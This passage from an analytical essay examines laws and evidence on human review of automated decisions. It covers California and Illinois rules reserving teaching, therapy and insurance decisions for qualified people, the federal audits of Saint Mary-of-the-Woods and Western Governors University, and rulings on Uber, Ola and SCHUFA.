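British data law has changed in a related way. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Since February 2026, organisations have generally been able to automate significant decisions if they provide the required safeguards. The change does not apply to decisions made before then.

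Like those who would judge software by its results, Parliament stopped treating human involvement in every decision as the normal condition for using software, but it did not replace that condition with a test of results. A lender must show that people its software refuses can complain, but not that the software refuses the right people. A human now reviews a decision only after it is made, and only if the person affected asks.

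Complaints are a weak substitute for measurement. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 200 applicants and one in ten of them asks for a review. Even if the reviewer corrects all 20 of those cases, 180 wrong refusals stand, and nothing in the lender's records shows that they were wrong.

Regulators often cannot measure the results directly. A lender can see whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but it never learns whether those it refused would have done so. An employer has the same problem with rejected applicants. An insurer that refuses a scan may never find out what the scan would have shown, and the patient's recovery would not prove that the refusal was right.

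Supporters of judging services by results say that a lender can accept a small random sample of the applicants its software would refuse and see how many repay. Where that would be too dangerous or expensive, as with surgery, a blind review of sample cases can be used instead. Both methods can show how often the software is wrong, so a regulator could set a maximum error rate that applied whether or not a human reviewed the decisions. But if an insurer had a 1 percent error rate on 300,000 claims, 3,000 patients would get the wrong answer even though the insurer had met its target, and the sample would identify only the few who happened to be in it.

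## The view that some work must be reserved for people

Some people think that certain work belongs to qualified people however well a machine does it. They would object to software refusing a patient's treatment even if it never made a mistake. Since 2024, several American states have passed laws that reserve some work in teaching, therapy and health insurance for qualified people. Supporters give three reasons, and each requires something different of the person doing the work.

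### Service, answerability and a hearing

One reason is that the person is part of what the customer is buying. Hall (2026), in *AIMing for Innovation and Student Protections in College Accreditation*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that students pay tuition for expert knowledge and guided instruction, and that without these they would be paying for "study hall sessions or software subscriptions". California's community college faculty association made a similar argument in evidence quoted in the Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *AB 2370* (2024), calling teaching "a profoundly human endeavor". By this reasoning, a course taught by software is a different product from one taught by a professor, even if students learn as much. But a student who understood the difference might still prefer the cheaper product, so the argument supports clear labelling about as well as it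 supports a ban. It is stronger when taxpayers are paying and expect a teacher.

Other supporters want somebody to answer for mistakes. A therapist can lose a licence, and a client or a court can ask the therapist to explain a decision. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, alleging that one of its chatbots had posed as a psychiatrist and given a made-up licence number. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), the state accused the company itself of practising medicine without a licence. If the lawsuit succeeds, a state can hold a company to account without any professional in between. A person can also answer for work without doing it. A clinic could pay a doctor to take the blame for software the doctor barely understands, which is close to what Green warned about.

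The argument from dignity is that people facing a serious decision should be able to put their case to someone who can understand what it would mean for them. Supporters often mix this with a claim about accuracy. For example, the office of Senator Becker, who wrote California's insurance law, warned in a statement that software has an incomplete picture of each patient and can therefore make errors. Better software might resolve that concern, but neither it nor a doctor's signature would satisfy a patient who objects that nobody listened, because on this view the insurer owes the patient somebody's attention.

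California's instructor law also sought to protect "all faculty jobs" in the community colleges, according to its author. That is a legitimate aim, but it does little for students if the employee who keeps the job doesn't teach them.

### California's rule for instructors

In early 2024 Assemblymember Sabrina Cervantes proposed that AI "shall not be used to replace faculty" in teaching community college students or interacting with them regularly. Her bill would have let colleges use AI only as a "peripheral tool" for tasks such as course development and tutoring. Cervantes replaced this text in April. CalMatters' *AB 2370* (2024) shows the versions side by side. The final law requires only that the instructor of record "shall be a person who meets the minimum qualifications" for faculty. No legislator voted against it. Senate staff knew of no community college that had replaced its teachers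 with AI.

The Office of Assemblymember Sabrina Cervantes' *Cervantes Bill to Protect Community College Faculty from Encroachment by Artificial Intelligence* (2024) promised that the bill would ensure students "are taught by qualified human faculty". The enacted law is narrower. It controls who holds the title of instructor but omits the first draft's limit on what software may do. A college could let software give every lesson and mark every essay without breaking this law, though it might then violate the federal interaction rule.

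California has since extended the rule. A 2025 law covers community college librarians, counsellors and administrators. SB 928, which the governor signed on 27 August 2026, covers faculty at California State University, including coaches. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026), expressly allows employees to use AI tools "in providing services" to students. The state's public schools got a similar rule in June. EdSource's *California law ensures humans, not AI, are teaching K-12 students* reports that lawmakers had considered sweeping restrictions on educational technology, but worried about how to implement them and settled for requiring staff to be "natural people".

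Hall warns that a rule about titles could let a college list one faculty member as the instructor for thousands of students while automated platforms, or other students, do the daily teaching. Hall calls this the "instructor of record loophole" and presents it as a risk if federal staffing standards weaken, which was the fear before the 2026 accreditation rulemaking. Hall does not say that colleges already do this. California's law would not prevent it, because the listed instructor is a qualified person. A college would comply even if she had 3,000 students, which at 40 hours a week for a 15-week term would leave her 12 minutes per student for the whole course.

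### Illinois's rule for therapists

Illinois wrote limits on the software as well as a rule about the person. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative work and for support such as keeping records, but must keep "full responsibility" for what it produces. The professional may not let AI:

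- "make independent therapeutic decisions"
- "directly interact" with clients in any therapeutic communication, which includes offering empathy or reassurance to someone in distress
- produce treatment plans or recommendations "without review and approval"
- "detect emotions or mental states"

If software records or transcribes a session to support the therapist, the client must first agree in writing. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

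The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. Its definition of a licensed professional also leaves out physicians, so the four limits apparently don't apply to psychiatrists.

### California's rule for insurers

California already required insurers to have a licensed clinician make any medical refusal. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) added that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide what is necessary, and they must do so "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

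The list of things software may not do doesn't include approving care. But the next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which read literally would cover approvals too. The law makes an exception for people who rely on prayer for healing, and it applies to managed care under Medi-Cal, the state's programme for people on low incomes, only with any required federal approval.

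The same part of the health code makes professionals answerable in an unusually practical way. When an insurer refuses treatment, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The more refusals a professional makes, the more calls they can expect. Suppose a medical director refuses 60,000 claims in a month, as one did at Cigna, and one refusal in a hundred leads to a ten-minute call. The director would spend 100 hours on the phone, and the doctors calling would soon learn whether the director knew anything about their patients.

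### What other states did in 2026

Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Colorado and Maine largely copied Illinois's law. Vermont requires a mental health professional to review and approve services that use AI. Tennessee's law is narrower because it regulates labelling, barring AI systems that advertise or represent themselves as qualified professionals.

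Manatt Health reports that Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota prohibited insurers from basing refusals solely on AI without human review. This wording is weaker than California's because "solely" leaves room for the same dispute as in European data law, over how little a person can do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

California's Senate voted 40 to none for SB 903, a therapy bill similar to the Illinois Act but stricter, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. The physician Azra Bihorac writes in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that Newsom found its restrictions too broad, including one that required a professional to directly approve routine screening results. On the day of the veto, Newsom signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing work that the law reserves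 for licensed health professionals.

### A counsellor who signs what the software wrote

All these laws specify who must act, but they are much vaguer about how much that person must do, and a provider can exploit this. Suppose a licensed counsellor in Illinois sees 25 clients a week. With each client's written consent, software transcribes the sessions, writes the notes and drafts a new treatment plan. On Friday afternoon she approves all 25 plans in five minutes, an average of 12 seconds each.

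The therapist conducts the sessions herself, so the company is allowed to offer them as therapy. The software never speaks to a client. The company would argue that the software didn't make an "independent" decision, because no plan took effect until she approved it. She also remains fully responsible, so a client's family could sue her if a plan overlooked the client's risk of suicide.

That leaves "review and approval". She plainly approved the plans. Whether she reviewed them depends on what "review" means, which the Act doesn't define. It sets no minimum time and doesn't require her to record what she read or changed. Nobody can read a treatment plan of any length in 12 seconds, so Illinois would have a good case if it had the timings. If it treated each plan as a violation, the penalties for that one Friday could reach $250,000. Reading each plan for ten minutes would have taken her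 about four hours. The penalty is large enough to deter her if she expects an inspector to find out, but the signed plans look the same whether or not she read them.

Her signature satisfies the argument from answerability. The clients also got most of the service they paid for, since a person listened to them for an hour each week. But the software decided what to do next and she only added her name, so her presence in that part of the work was nominal.

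The ban on direct interaction is harder to evade than the duty to review, at least in a consulting room, where the client can see who is talking. But in therapy by text message, software could write each reply and the counsellor could press "send". This would probably break the Act, because AI may only give support that does not involve therapeutic communication, but the client would have no way to know.

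A stricter verb in the law helps somewhat. California requires an insurer's doctor to review and consider the patient's history, which a doctor who never opens the file can't claim to have done. But the law limits only how long the insurer may take, normally five business days and 72 hours in urgent cases, and sets no minimum time for the doctor's review. According to Manatt Health, a Texas rule requires behaviour analysts, who treat behavioural problems, to personally review all AI-assisted treatment materials and record in the client's file that they verified them. This record gives an inspector something to ask about, although a counsellor willing to sign an unread plan might also sign a false record.

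The counsellor may also not feel free to refuse, because her employer bought the software and may expect her to get through the queue. California's AB 2575 would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding such systems, and limited a company's ability to defend itself by blaming a clinician for not overriding the AI. Newsom vetoed it too, objecting that it would make the state's Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards. Bihorac argues, in discussing the vetoes, that naming the clinician doesn't settle what happens when she has to resist a system her institution wants everyone to use.

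### Help for people who would otherwise get none

Reserving work for people also makes it more expensive and harder to get. Suppose 100 people in a rural county need therapy and the local therapists have room for 60. Barring software from therapy would still leave the other 40 without a therapist. Reed Smith, a law firm, notes that California's shortage of mental health providers has already led more people to use AI tools. In Illinois, the 40 could still turn to peer support or self-help materials, and probably to a general-purpose chatbot, as long as nobody offers it as therapy. Illinois's law might therefore leave people using a chatbot that nobody had tested for treating depression, while barring a program that clinicians had designed and tested for that purpose.

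Therapists reply that bad therapy can be worse than none. Joy Alafia, who runs California's association of marriage and family therapists, warned in a release from the Office of Senator Padilla that technology can miss emotional cues, "exacerbate psychotic episodes" or validate whatever a client says. Alafia's members stand to lose work to such technology, but people in a crisis are badly placed to judge the quality of their treatment, which is a large part of why states license therapists.

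Supporters can add that software might replace therapists rather than supplement them. Once insurers can pay for a cheap program, they may stop paying for therapists, and the 60 people who have therapists would then lose them. Colorado has barred insurers from paying for psychotherapy performed by AI. This protects the 60, but it also prevents insurance from covering AI therapy for the 40 people without a therapist.

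The reply about harm depends on evidence that could change. Vermont left room for this by exempting studies approved by a research ethics or privacy board (Digital Health Insights, 2026). Utah has gone further, with agreements that relax its rules for a company that renews prescriptions with AI and for an AI psychiatry company, but its medical licensing board demanded in April that the state suspend the prescription pilot. If a trial showed that a particular program safely helped people who would otherwise wait a year, a blanket ban would be hard to defend. The arguments from service and dignity are weak when the alternative is no therapist, and a company could answer for the program's mistakes.

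This objection has much less force against the insurance law. A patient doesn't lose treatment because a doctor has to look at the file before the insurer can refuse coverage. The requirement takes up doctors' time, which the insurer's members eventually pay for.

California's instructor law costs colleges almost nothing, but only because one salary can cover any number of students. If lawmakers capped each instructor at 100 students, the college with 3,000 would have to pay 30 instructors instead of one. Each student's share of an instructor's time would rise from 12 minutes a term to six hours.

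## What federal auditors accepted as evidence of teaching

Even if a college had one instructor for every 100 students, someone would still have to check whether the instructors taught them. People who want the law to list required acts expect an inspector to learn this from records, but those who favor testing reviewers doubt that records are enough. Auditors for the US Department of Education's inspector general tried to use records to answer the question at Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College and Western Governors University (WGU). They concluded that at least half the students at each were on correspondence courses, and recommended that the two return about $755 million in federal student aid. In 2019 the Department decided that neither had to repay it.

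The inspector general can recommend a penalty but can't impose one. WCET explained after the second audit that the recommendations go to Federal Student Aid, the office that runs the aid programmes, and that the education secretary has the final say.

### Saint Mary-of-the-Woods

Saint Mary-of-the-Woods is a small Catholic college in Indiana that has taught students at a distance since 1973. The auditors examined the years 2005 to 2010 and published their findings in 2012. They recommended ending the college's participation in federal student aid and making it return more than $42 million, according to the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report*.

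WCET (2012) describes how the auditors reached that result. They looked mainly at the technology the courses used and at who started the contact between students and instructors. The college had course software and online discussions, but the auditors found that people rarely used them. They also found that instructors "did not deliver lectures or initiate discussions with students", and that students decided for themselves whether to seek tutoring. As further evidence, they compared the college's wording for this programme with its wording for its online one. The college disputed the findings about lectures and discussions. Russ Poulin, who wrote WCET's account, saw problems with the arguments on both sides.

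The wording of a brochure was weak evidence of teaching, especially once colleges knew that auditors read it, because a college can rewrite its brochure without changing its courses. Poulin advised readers to be careful how they described their programmes. In 2016 WCET published a post on competency-based education (CBE) titled "Why We Need to Stop Using 'Self-Paced' in CBE Descriptions".

The case stayed open for more than seven years. In January 2016 Poulin heard second-hand that the Department had offered to settle for a smaller sum, but that even this would bankrupt the college. The Department reversed the finding in October 2019. According to Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College's *SMWC found compliant with Title IV* (2019), officials had reviewed records of interactions between students and academic staff in the audited years, along with the accreditor's favourable findings. If the college's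 account is right, officials changed their minds partly because of records that were by then nine to fourteen years old, and a college that had thrown them away might have lost.

### Who counted as an instructor at WGU

The second case was much larger. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Western Governors University Was Not Eligible to Participate in the Title IV* (2017) covers July 2013 to June 2014, when WGU had 61,180 students and offered 980 courses. WGU divided a professor's work among five groups of staff. Its accreditor, the Northwest Commission on Colleges and Universities, recognised all five as faculty.

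| Role | Work | Did the auditors count them as instructors? |
|---|---|---|
| Student mentor | Calls each student every week or two about progress, study habits and the programme | No |
| Course mentor | Helps students with the content of a course, mostly when they ask, and runs some live events | Yes |
| Evaluator | Assesses students' assignments and gives feedback | Yes |
| Product manager | Develops and manages programmes | No |
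| Council member | Helps approve the curriculum | No |

Neither the statute nor the regulations defined "instructor" at the time, so the auditors used the word's ordinary meaning, someone who teaches the subject matter of the course. They looked at how the accreditor described each role, read WGU's job descriptions, and interviewed an associate provost, three course mentors and six student mentors. The accreditor described student mentors as advisers and course mentors as teachers. The associate provost said student mentors weren't subject experts, and none of the six student mentors described teaching course content as part of the job.

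Much of the case depended on the student mentors, because they were the only staff in regular contact with every student. The auditors accepted that the mentors' calls were regular. WGU argued that the calls were also substantive, since the accreditor had recognised student mentors as faculty and the law left academic judgements to accreditors. It added that the mentors had at least a master's degree and discussed learning and assessments with students. The auditors replied that the statute requires interaction with an "instructor", not just any member of the faculty.

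The auditors had the stronger argument. When the Department repeated its warning about token e-mail contact in 2006, it specifically mentioned assistants "who may or may not have subject matter expertise". WGU relied on a December 2014 letter in which the Department allowed colleges to divide teaching among several people, but that letter came almost six months after the audited year had ended. In the summary of its response, WGU quoted the letter as requiring staff "who meet accrediting agency standards" and replaced the next words, "for providing instruction in the subject matter being discussed", with an ellipsis. Those words fit a course mentor much better than a student mentor. WGU did print the full passage later in the same response.

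### From 69 courses to $712,670,616

The auditors reviewed 102 of the 980 courses. These were the courses required by the three largest degree programmes, in business management, school teaching and nursing. Other programmes used many of the same courses, so 39,398 students, or 64 percent of the total, were enrolled in at least one of the 102.

For each course, the auditors read the outline, pacing guide and calendar of live events, and counted the planned interactions with an instructor. They included webinars, meetings with a course mentor, and assignments on which an evaluator had to give feedback. They excluded computer-graded tests, even though these came with automated "coaching reports". Recorded lectures and readings counted only if the student then had to discuss them with an instructor. An invitation in the outline to contact a course mentor for help didn't count.

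The auditors classed 69 of the 102 courses as correspondence courses. The table adds up the students in them, counting each student once.

| Planned interactions with an instructor | Courses | Students added | Running share of all students |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 32,927 | 53.8% |
| One | 27 | 3,431 | 59.4% |
| Two | 10 | 1,541 | 61.9% |

The auditors left the other 33 courses unclassified because WGU was already over the 50 percent limit. Under the Department's handbook, a student who takes a single correspondence course counts as a correspondence student, no matter how much teaching the student gets in other courses, so 7 percent of WGU's courses could make the whole university ineligible. The 32 courses with no planned interaction would have been enough by themselves to make it ineligible.

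One of WGU's stronger complaints concerned a test that the auditors left out of their published findings, which the university found in working papers it had obtained. A course passed if its design included at least three interactions, which could be live events, assignments with feedback, or a mixture of the two. WGU called the number arbitrary. The auditors answered that they had considered all the evidence together, but none of the 69 courses that failed had more than two planned interactions, the result one would expect if they had applied the test. WGU was right that no college could have known about the number three. But if the auditors had accepted a single interaction as enough, 53.8 percent of students would still have been on correspondence courses. To get below half, WGU would have needed to remove more than 2,300 students from that count.

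WGU was also mistaken in objecting that a review of a tenth of its courses couldn't support a conclusion about the whole university. The limit the auditors applied concerns students, and they counted the students from WGU's own enrolment file. Reviewing more courses could only have raised the total.

A college that fails the test loses its eligibility on the last day of the year tested, which for WGU was 30 June 2014. The auditors therefore recommended that WGU return everything it received in the following two years, $331,617,338 and then $381,053,278, a total of $712,670,616. They also wanted back any money it had received since, and asked Federal Student Aid to check earlier years. The total included aid for students who took none of the 69 courses, so it wasn't an estimate of what students had lost.

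### Whether anyone looked at the teaching

Many critics objected that the auditors had read course plans but never watched a course. Michael Horn, in Education Next's *Government Accountability Goes Unaccountable*, compared this to auditing a Yale lecture course by reading the syllabus and noting that it described no conversations with the professor. Horn is an editor of the magazine and a long-standing advocate of new kinds of college.

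The comparison is only partly fair. A Yale professor has to lecture at fixed times, and an auditor could confirm this from the timetable. In the files for the 69 WGU courses, the auditors found no specific meeting or webinar with a course mentor. But Horn was right that the auditors didn't observe any teaching, and a plan may leave out much of the teaching that takes place.

WGU said that its plans did that. By its account, mentors used data to spot students who were struggling, then phoned or emailed them. No outline could list these contacts, because nobody can predict when a student will get stuck. WGU said that the mentors' notes recorded them and that the auditors had ignored the notes. The auditors replied that WGU had given them no evidence that course mentors started such contacts regularly. One course mentor had estimated that about half of students needed no individual help.

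This is the weakest part of the audit, because the auditors had access to WGU's records of mentors' discussions. They had judged those records reliable enough to use elsewhere in the same audit, to establish when particular students had started or stopped studying. They could have drawn 200 enrolments at random from the 69 courses and counted how many of those students had heard from a course mentor without asking. If 30 had, the auditors could have been fairly confident that the share across all enrolments in those courses was between 11 and 21 percent. At 15 minutes per enrolment, the work would have taken 50 hours, in an audit whose fieldwork ran from November 2014 to September 2016.

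The auditors had a legal reason to judge courses by their plans. Congress had defined distance education by what the technology is used to support, and the auditors took this to be a question about how a course is designed. On that reading, a mentor's unplanned phone calls can't make a course qualify as distance education if its design doesn't provide for them, but a course with a good plan can qualify even if the instructor does very little.

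WCET had a different complaint, about the kind of contact the auditors wanted. Poulin thought they were looking for contact that the instructor starts and schedules, and said, "That's not interaction, that's dissemination." An hour's help with accounting didn't count if the student had phoned the course mentor to ask for it, while a scheduled webinar counted without the auditors checking whether anyone attended. Poulin's point is a good one, although the auditors took their preference for contact the instructor starts from the federal description of a correspondence course.

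WGU argued that students interacted with an instructor whenever they used interactive material that a faculty member had designed. A correspondence school could say much the same of a textbook, and the auditors answered that this would erase the distinction Congress had made between distance education and correspondence courses. WGU also said that the auditors had counted only live contact, contrary to the statute, but they had counted evaluators' written feedback.

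The same disagreement about availability came up in a separate finding. Students needed a minimum number of weeks of instruction to receive aid on WGU's schedule. WGU claimed 52 weeks a year because its learning materials were available in all 52. For nine students, the auditors counted only the weeks in which their courses included an exam, an assignment or a live event. One student had 52 such weeks, and the other eight had between 8 and 40.

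### The Department's decision

In January 2019 the Department decided not to seek repayment from WGU because, it said, the guidance available to colleges had been unclear. The outcome surprised few people. Education Next's *In the News* pointed out that WGU had support from both parties and that the Obama administration had also praised its model.

The reason was sound, whatever the politics. The auditors had no official definition to apply, and their expectations had changed since the first audit. According to WCET (2016), the auditors at Saint Mary-of-the-Woods had focused on technology, self-pacing and who started the contact, and further criteria appeared later. A college that set up its courses in 2013 couldn't have worked out from the law that it needed three planned interactions per course.

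But unclear guidance is a reason not to punish a college whether or not its students were taught, so it doesn't show that WGU's courses were adequate or rebut the auditors' evidence about the student mentors. Nine months later, the Department also reversed the Saint Mary-of-the-Woods finding. The inspector general had now lost both cases without getting a clear ruling on what evidence of teaching would be enough. A college facing a similar audit could reasonably expect to keep its money if it could wait for the Department's decision.

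The audits still affected what colleges did. EdSurge's *Federal Audit Says WGU Lacks Faculty Interaction, Recommending It Return $700 Million* (2017) reported that some colleges had been waiting for the WGU result before starting their own competency-based programmes. The Department kept the auditors' distinction between teaching and advising when it finally defined the terms in 2020.

Colleges could not rely on the Department's routine reviews for guidance either. In April 2017, less than a month after the auditors sent WGU their draft findings, another team in the Department closed a review of the university with "no significant findings identified". That team had checked only how WGU dealt with students who withdrew. Hackett reported for NASFAA, the financial-aid officers' association, that an earlier inspector general audit had found weaknesses in these reviews, including in how they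 handled distance education.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Course designs take little work to check and cover every student at once. They are good evidence that teaching was missing when a college has no reason to disguise the fact, and WGU seems to have been frank in its outlines, but they don't reliably show that teaching took place. Under the test in the auditors' working papers, WGU could have brought all 69 courses up to standard by adding 160 webinars to its plans: three for each of 32 courses, two for each of 27 and one for each of 10. If it had repeated them all monthly, because students can start in any month, hour-long webinars would have taken 1,920 hours a year. That is about what one full-time employee works, for courses with nearly 38,000 students. The auditors might have objected to such an obvious fix, even though the plans would have included everything they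 counted.

A college can also give auditors the wrong plan, even by accident. WGU didn't date its course outlines or track their versions, so the auditors couldn't confirm they had the right ones. They relied on a written statement from an associate provost.

Advertising and other descriptions are stronger evidence when something else supports them. WGU denied that its courses were self-paced, but its website told students that they could finish as soon as they passed the assessments, and three of its officials said that the courses were self-paced. The auditors then checked the enrolment data, which WGU could not have rewritten before the audit, unlike its website. WGU expected undergraduates to complete at least 12 units in a six-month term. Students completed six or fewer units in about 20,000 of nearly 66,000 student terms, and 80 or more in 11 terms.

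**Logs of calls and messages** show what happened to particular students, so they can prove that a college isn't following its own policy. WGU's rules called for mentors and students to be in contact at least every two weeks. In a sample of students who had withdrawn or earned no credit in a term, the auditors found three who had gone 75, 52 and 28 days without mentor contact. These students weren't typical, and WGU said that all three came back and completed the term.

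The auditors did not accept a log entry for a mass email, or for a mentor's failed attempt to reach a student, as evidence that the student was studying. An inspector checking whether an instructor was teaching could use a similar rule and count only the instructor's exchanges with individual students about course content.

**Staffing ratios** limit how much teaching is possible. The auditors didn't use them against WGU, but they are hard to fake because a college has to pay the people it counts. Suppose a university has 60,000 students and 50 people who teach course content, each working 40 hours a week. Even if they did nothing else, they could give each student an average of only two minutes a week. An inspector could conclude from this alone that most students get no regular individual attention. With 500 people, the limit would be 20 minutes, which is enough for real contact but doesn't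 show that any took place. The ratio also depends on whom the college includes. WGU would look generously staffed if an inspector counted student mentors, and much less so if not. The accreditor that has asked for YourPace's ratio of students to faculty will also have to check who is counted as faculty.

Interviews gave the auditors their most convincing evidence about who taught, because the staff's answers hurt their employer's case. The auditors interviewed only six student mentors, but all six said they did not teach course content. If half of WGU's student mentors had taught it, a random sample of six would include no teachers only about once in 64 tries. Interviews work best in the first audit of this kind, because after 2017 any college with a similar staff structure knew which answers could make it lose federal aid, and could rewrite job descriptions and brief employees accordingly.

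The auditors listed no students among their sources on WGU's teaching roles, although students know best who taught them. WGU cited a national survey in which 72 percent of its students rated their interactions with faculty as very good or excellent, compared with 60 percent elsewhere. But WGU calls its student mentors faculty, so the figure may largely reflect friendly calls about study habits. Asking students who last explained something in the course to them, and when, would be more useful. Students would have little reason to protect the college, except that they could lose their own aid if the auditors found against it.

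Samples of feedback are the most direct evidence of teaching. The auditors counted an assignment as an interaction if the course plan required an evaluator to respond to it, even if only to say that the work was adequate or needed revision. They didn't assess whether evaluators' comments taught students anything, so they may have been too generous to the courses with one or two assignments. Reading 100 pieces of feedback would have shown how many contained an explanation. It might also have helped WGU, which said that students often revised an assignment several times in response to comments, so a plan with a single assignment could have led to four or five exchanges with an evaluator.

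An inspector could check whether the instructor or software wrote the comments by choosing ten assignments, giving the instructor the students' work without the comments, and asking what was wrong with it and what each student did next. An instructor who has marked 200 essays won't remember all ten, but should be able to discuss the work sensibly and recognise some of it. One who released the software's comments unread will probably do worse, particularly on what the students did next.

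It also matters who chooses the examples. Colleges now collect evidence in advance, course by course. Bakersfield College's *Notes for Regular and Substantive Interaction Reviewer* (2026) is a form with numbered spaces for evidence under headings such as direct instruction and feedback on coursework. A reviewer could fill the spaces under feedback with the instructor's five best comments, all to the same two students. If an inspector picks the students instead, and checks the logs, the feedback and an interview for each one, the college can be confident of passing only if it has taught nearly everyone.

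## What courts and regulators accepted as evidence of human review

People who review a machine's output usually leave less evidence of their work than teachers do. When drivers, borrowers and patients have challenged automated decisions, companies have usually answered that a person made the decision. Judges and regulators have then had to decide what evidence would prove this.

### Uber's risk team

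Uber told four drivers, three based in Britain and one in Portugal, that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. They sued in Amsterdam, arguing that software had dismissed them. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, Uber responded that its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud and that employees on a risk team then investigated. Uber said its internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account.

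In 2021 the district court relied on Uber's explanation of its procedure and found that there had been "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq. In April 2023 the appeal court disagreed for three of the four drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but the court found that it hadn't shown this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The judges had no examples or figures for cases in which the team used a conversation with a suspended driver to decide whether to make the suspension permanent.

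The fourth driver lost on this point because nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him or her before closing the account. Uber's formal procedure was the same for all four drivers, but the appeal court looked for evidence that somebody had followed it in each case. The interview was the only such evidence that the court found persuasive.

An interview is useful evidence because the driver may know something that isn't in the data. An employee who rechecks trip data showing a long detour won't learn from it that the police had closed the road, but the driver can explain this. However, an employee can also hold the interview after already making the decision. Some fraud is clear from the records alone, so a reviewer may do the job properly without interviewing the driver. The appeal court ruled against Uber because the company had the records of what the Kraków team did and failed to explain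 how the team had affected the result. The court didn't establish that the team had done nothing.

The court also limited the right to an explanation of an algorithm to solely automated decisions, which Metikoš (2023) criticises in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the Uber and Ola rulings. Under the court's reading, a driver has to establish that the human review was nominal before finding out how the software reached its result. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which granted a request for an explanation in 2020 even though the decision wasn't fully automated. The Austrian approach would make nominal review easier to expose, because a driver who knew what the software had flagged could ask what the reviewer had added.

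Where the right did apply, the court required the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight, and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold everything. Uber was slow to comply, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

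The other two rulings of April 2023 dealt with drivers' requests for information from Uber and its rival Ola. The Ola drivers asked about their fraud probability scores, their "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys, according to WageIndicator. According to a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the court treated several activities across the three cases as automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices and calculating fraud scores. The fraud scores are notable because a score doesn't remove a driver until a person or system acts on it.

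### The fine for suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers it flagged for suspected fraud. The authority said the software had also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French data-protection regulator, which cooperated in the investigation, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

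In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, Uber responded that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never permanently closed an account without an employee's involvement. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only low-rating deactivations in one year, so it doesn't show how many drivers lost income while Uber investigated them for fraud.

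The two sides disagree about whether an employee or the software entered each permanent deactivation for low ratings, which account histories should show. Even a careful later review would not help Uber with the temporary suspensions, because the authority treated suspension itself as a significant decision that had to be reviewed before it took effect. For example, a suspended driver who normally earns €150 a day loses €450 if a reviewer takes three days to open the case.

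Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (8 October 2026) confirms that there is no final judgment. In a separate collective action brought in 2026, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaks the same rule by automatically allocating rides and pay. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as a set of conditions under which companies may automate decisions.

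### SCHUFA and the score that a lender follows

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused credit to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied unfavourable information. When OQ asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

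On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected that division of labour. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. It had no evidence about how particular loan officers worked.

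The judges were worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could decline to explain the score because it had made no decision. The lender would have to answer the applicant but might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, which has the information.

Having a loan officer make the final decision therefore doesn't necessarily keep the process outside Article 22. But "draws strongly" has no numerical threshold, and a high refusal rate is ambiguous evidence. Suppose a bank's officers refuse 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. They may be copying the score, or the applications may be weak. If officers who read the same files without the scores would have refused 95, the score changed very little. If they would have refused 60, the score probably decided 37 cases.

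SCHUFA responded to the ruling that most of its customers consider the score important but not usually decisive by itself. The Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether national law allowed the scoring anyway. PPC Land reports three later decisions on credit scoring: Austria's data-protection authority ruled automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores that November, and a Berlin court in August 2026 upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers.

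### Cigna's defence of fast refusals

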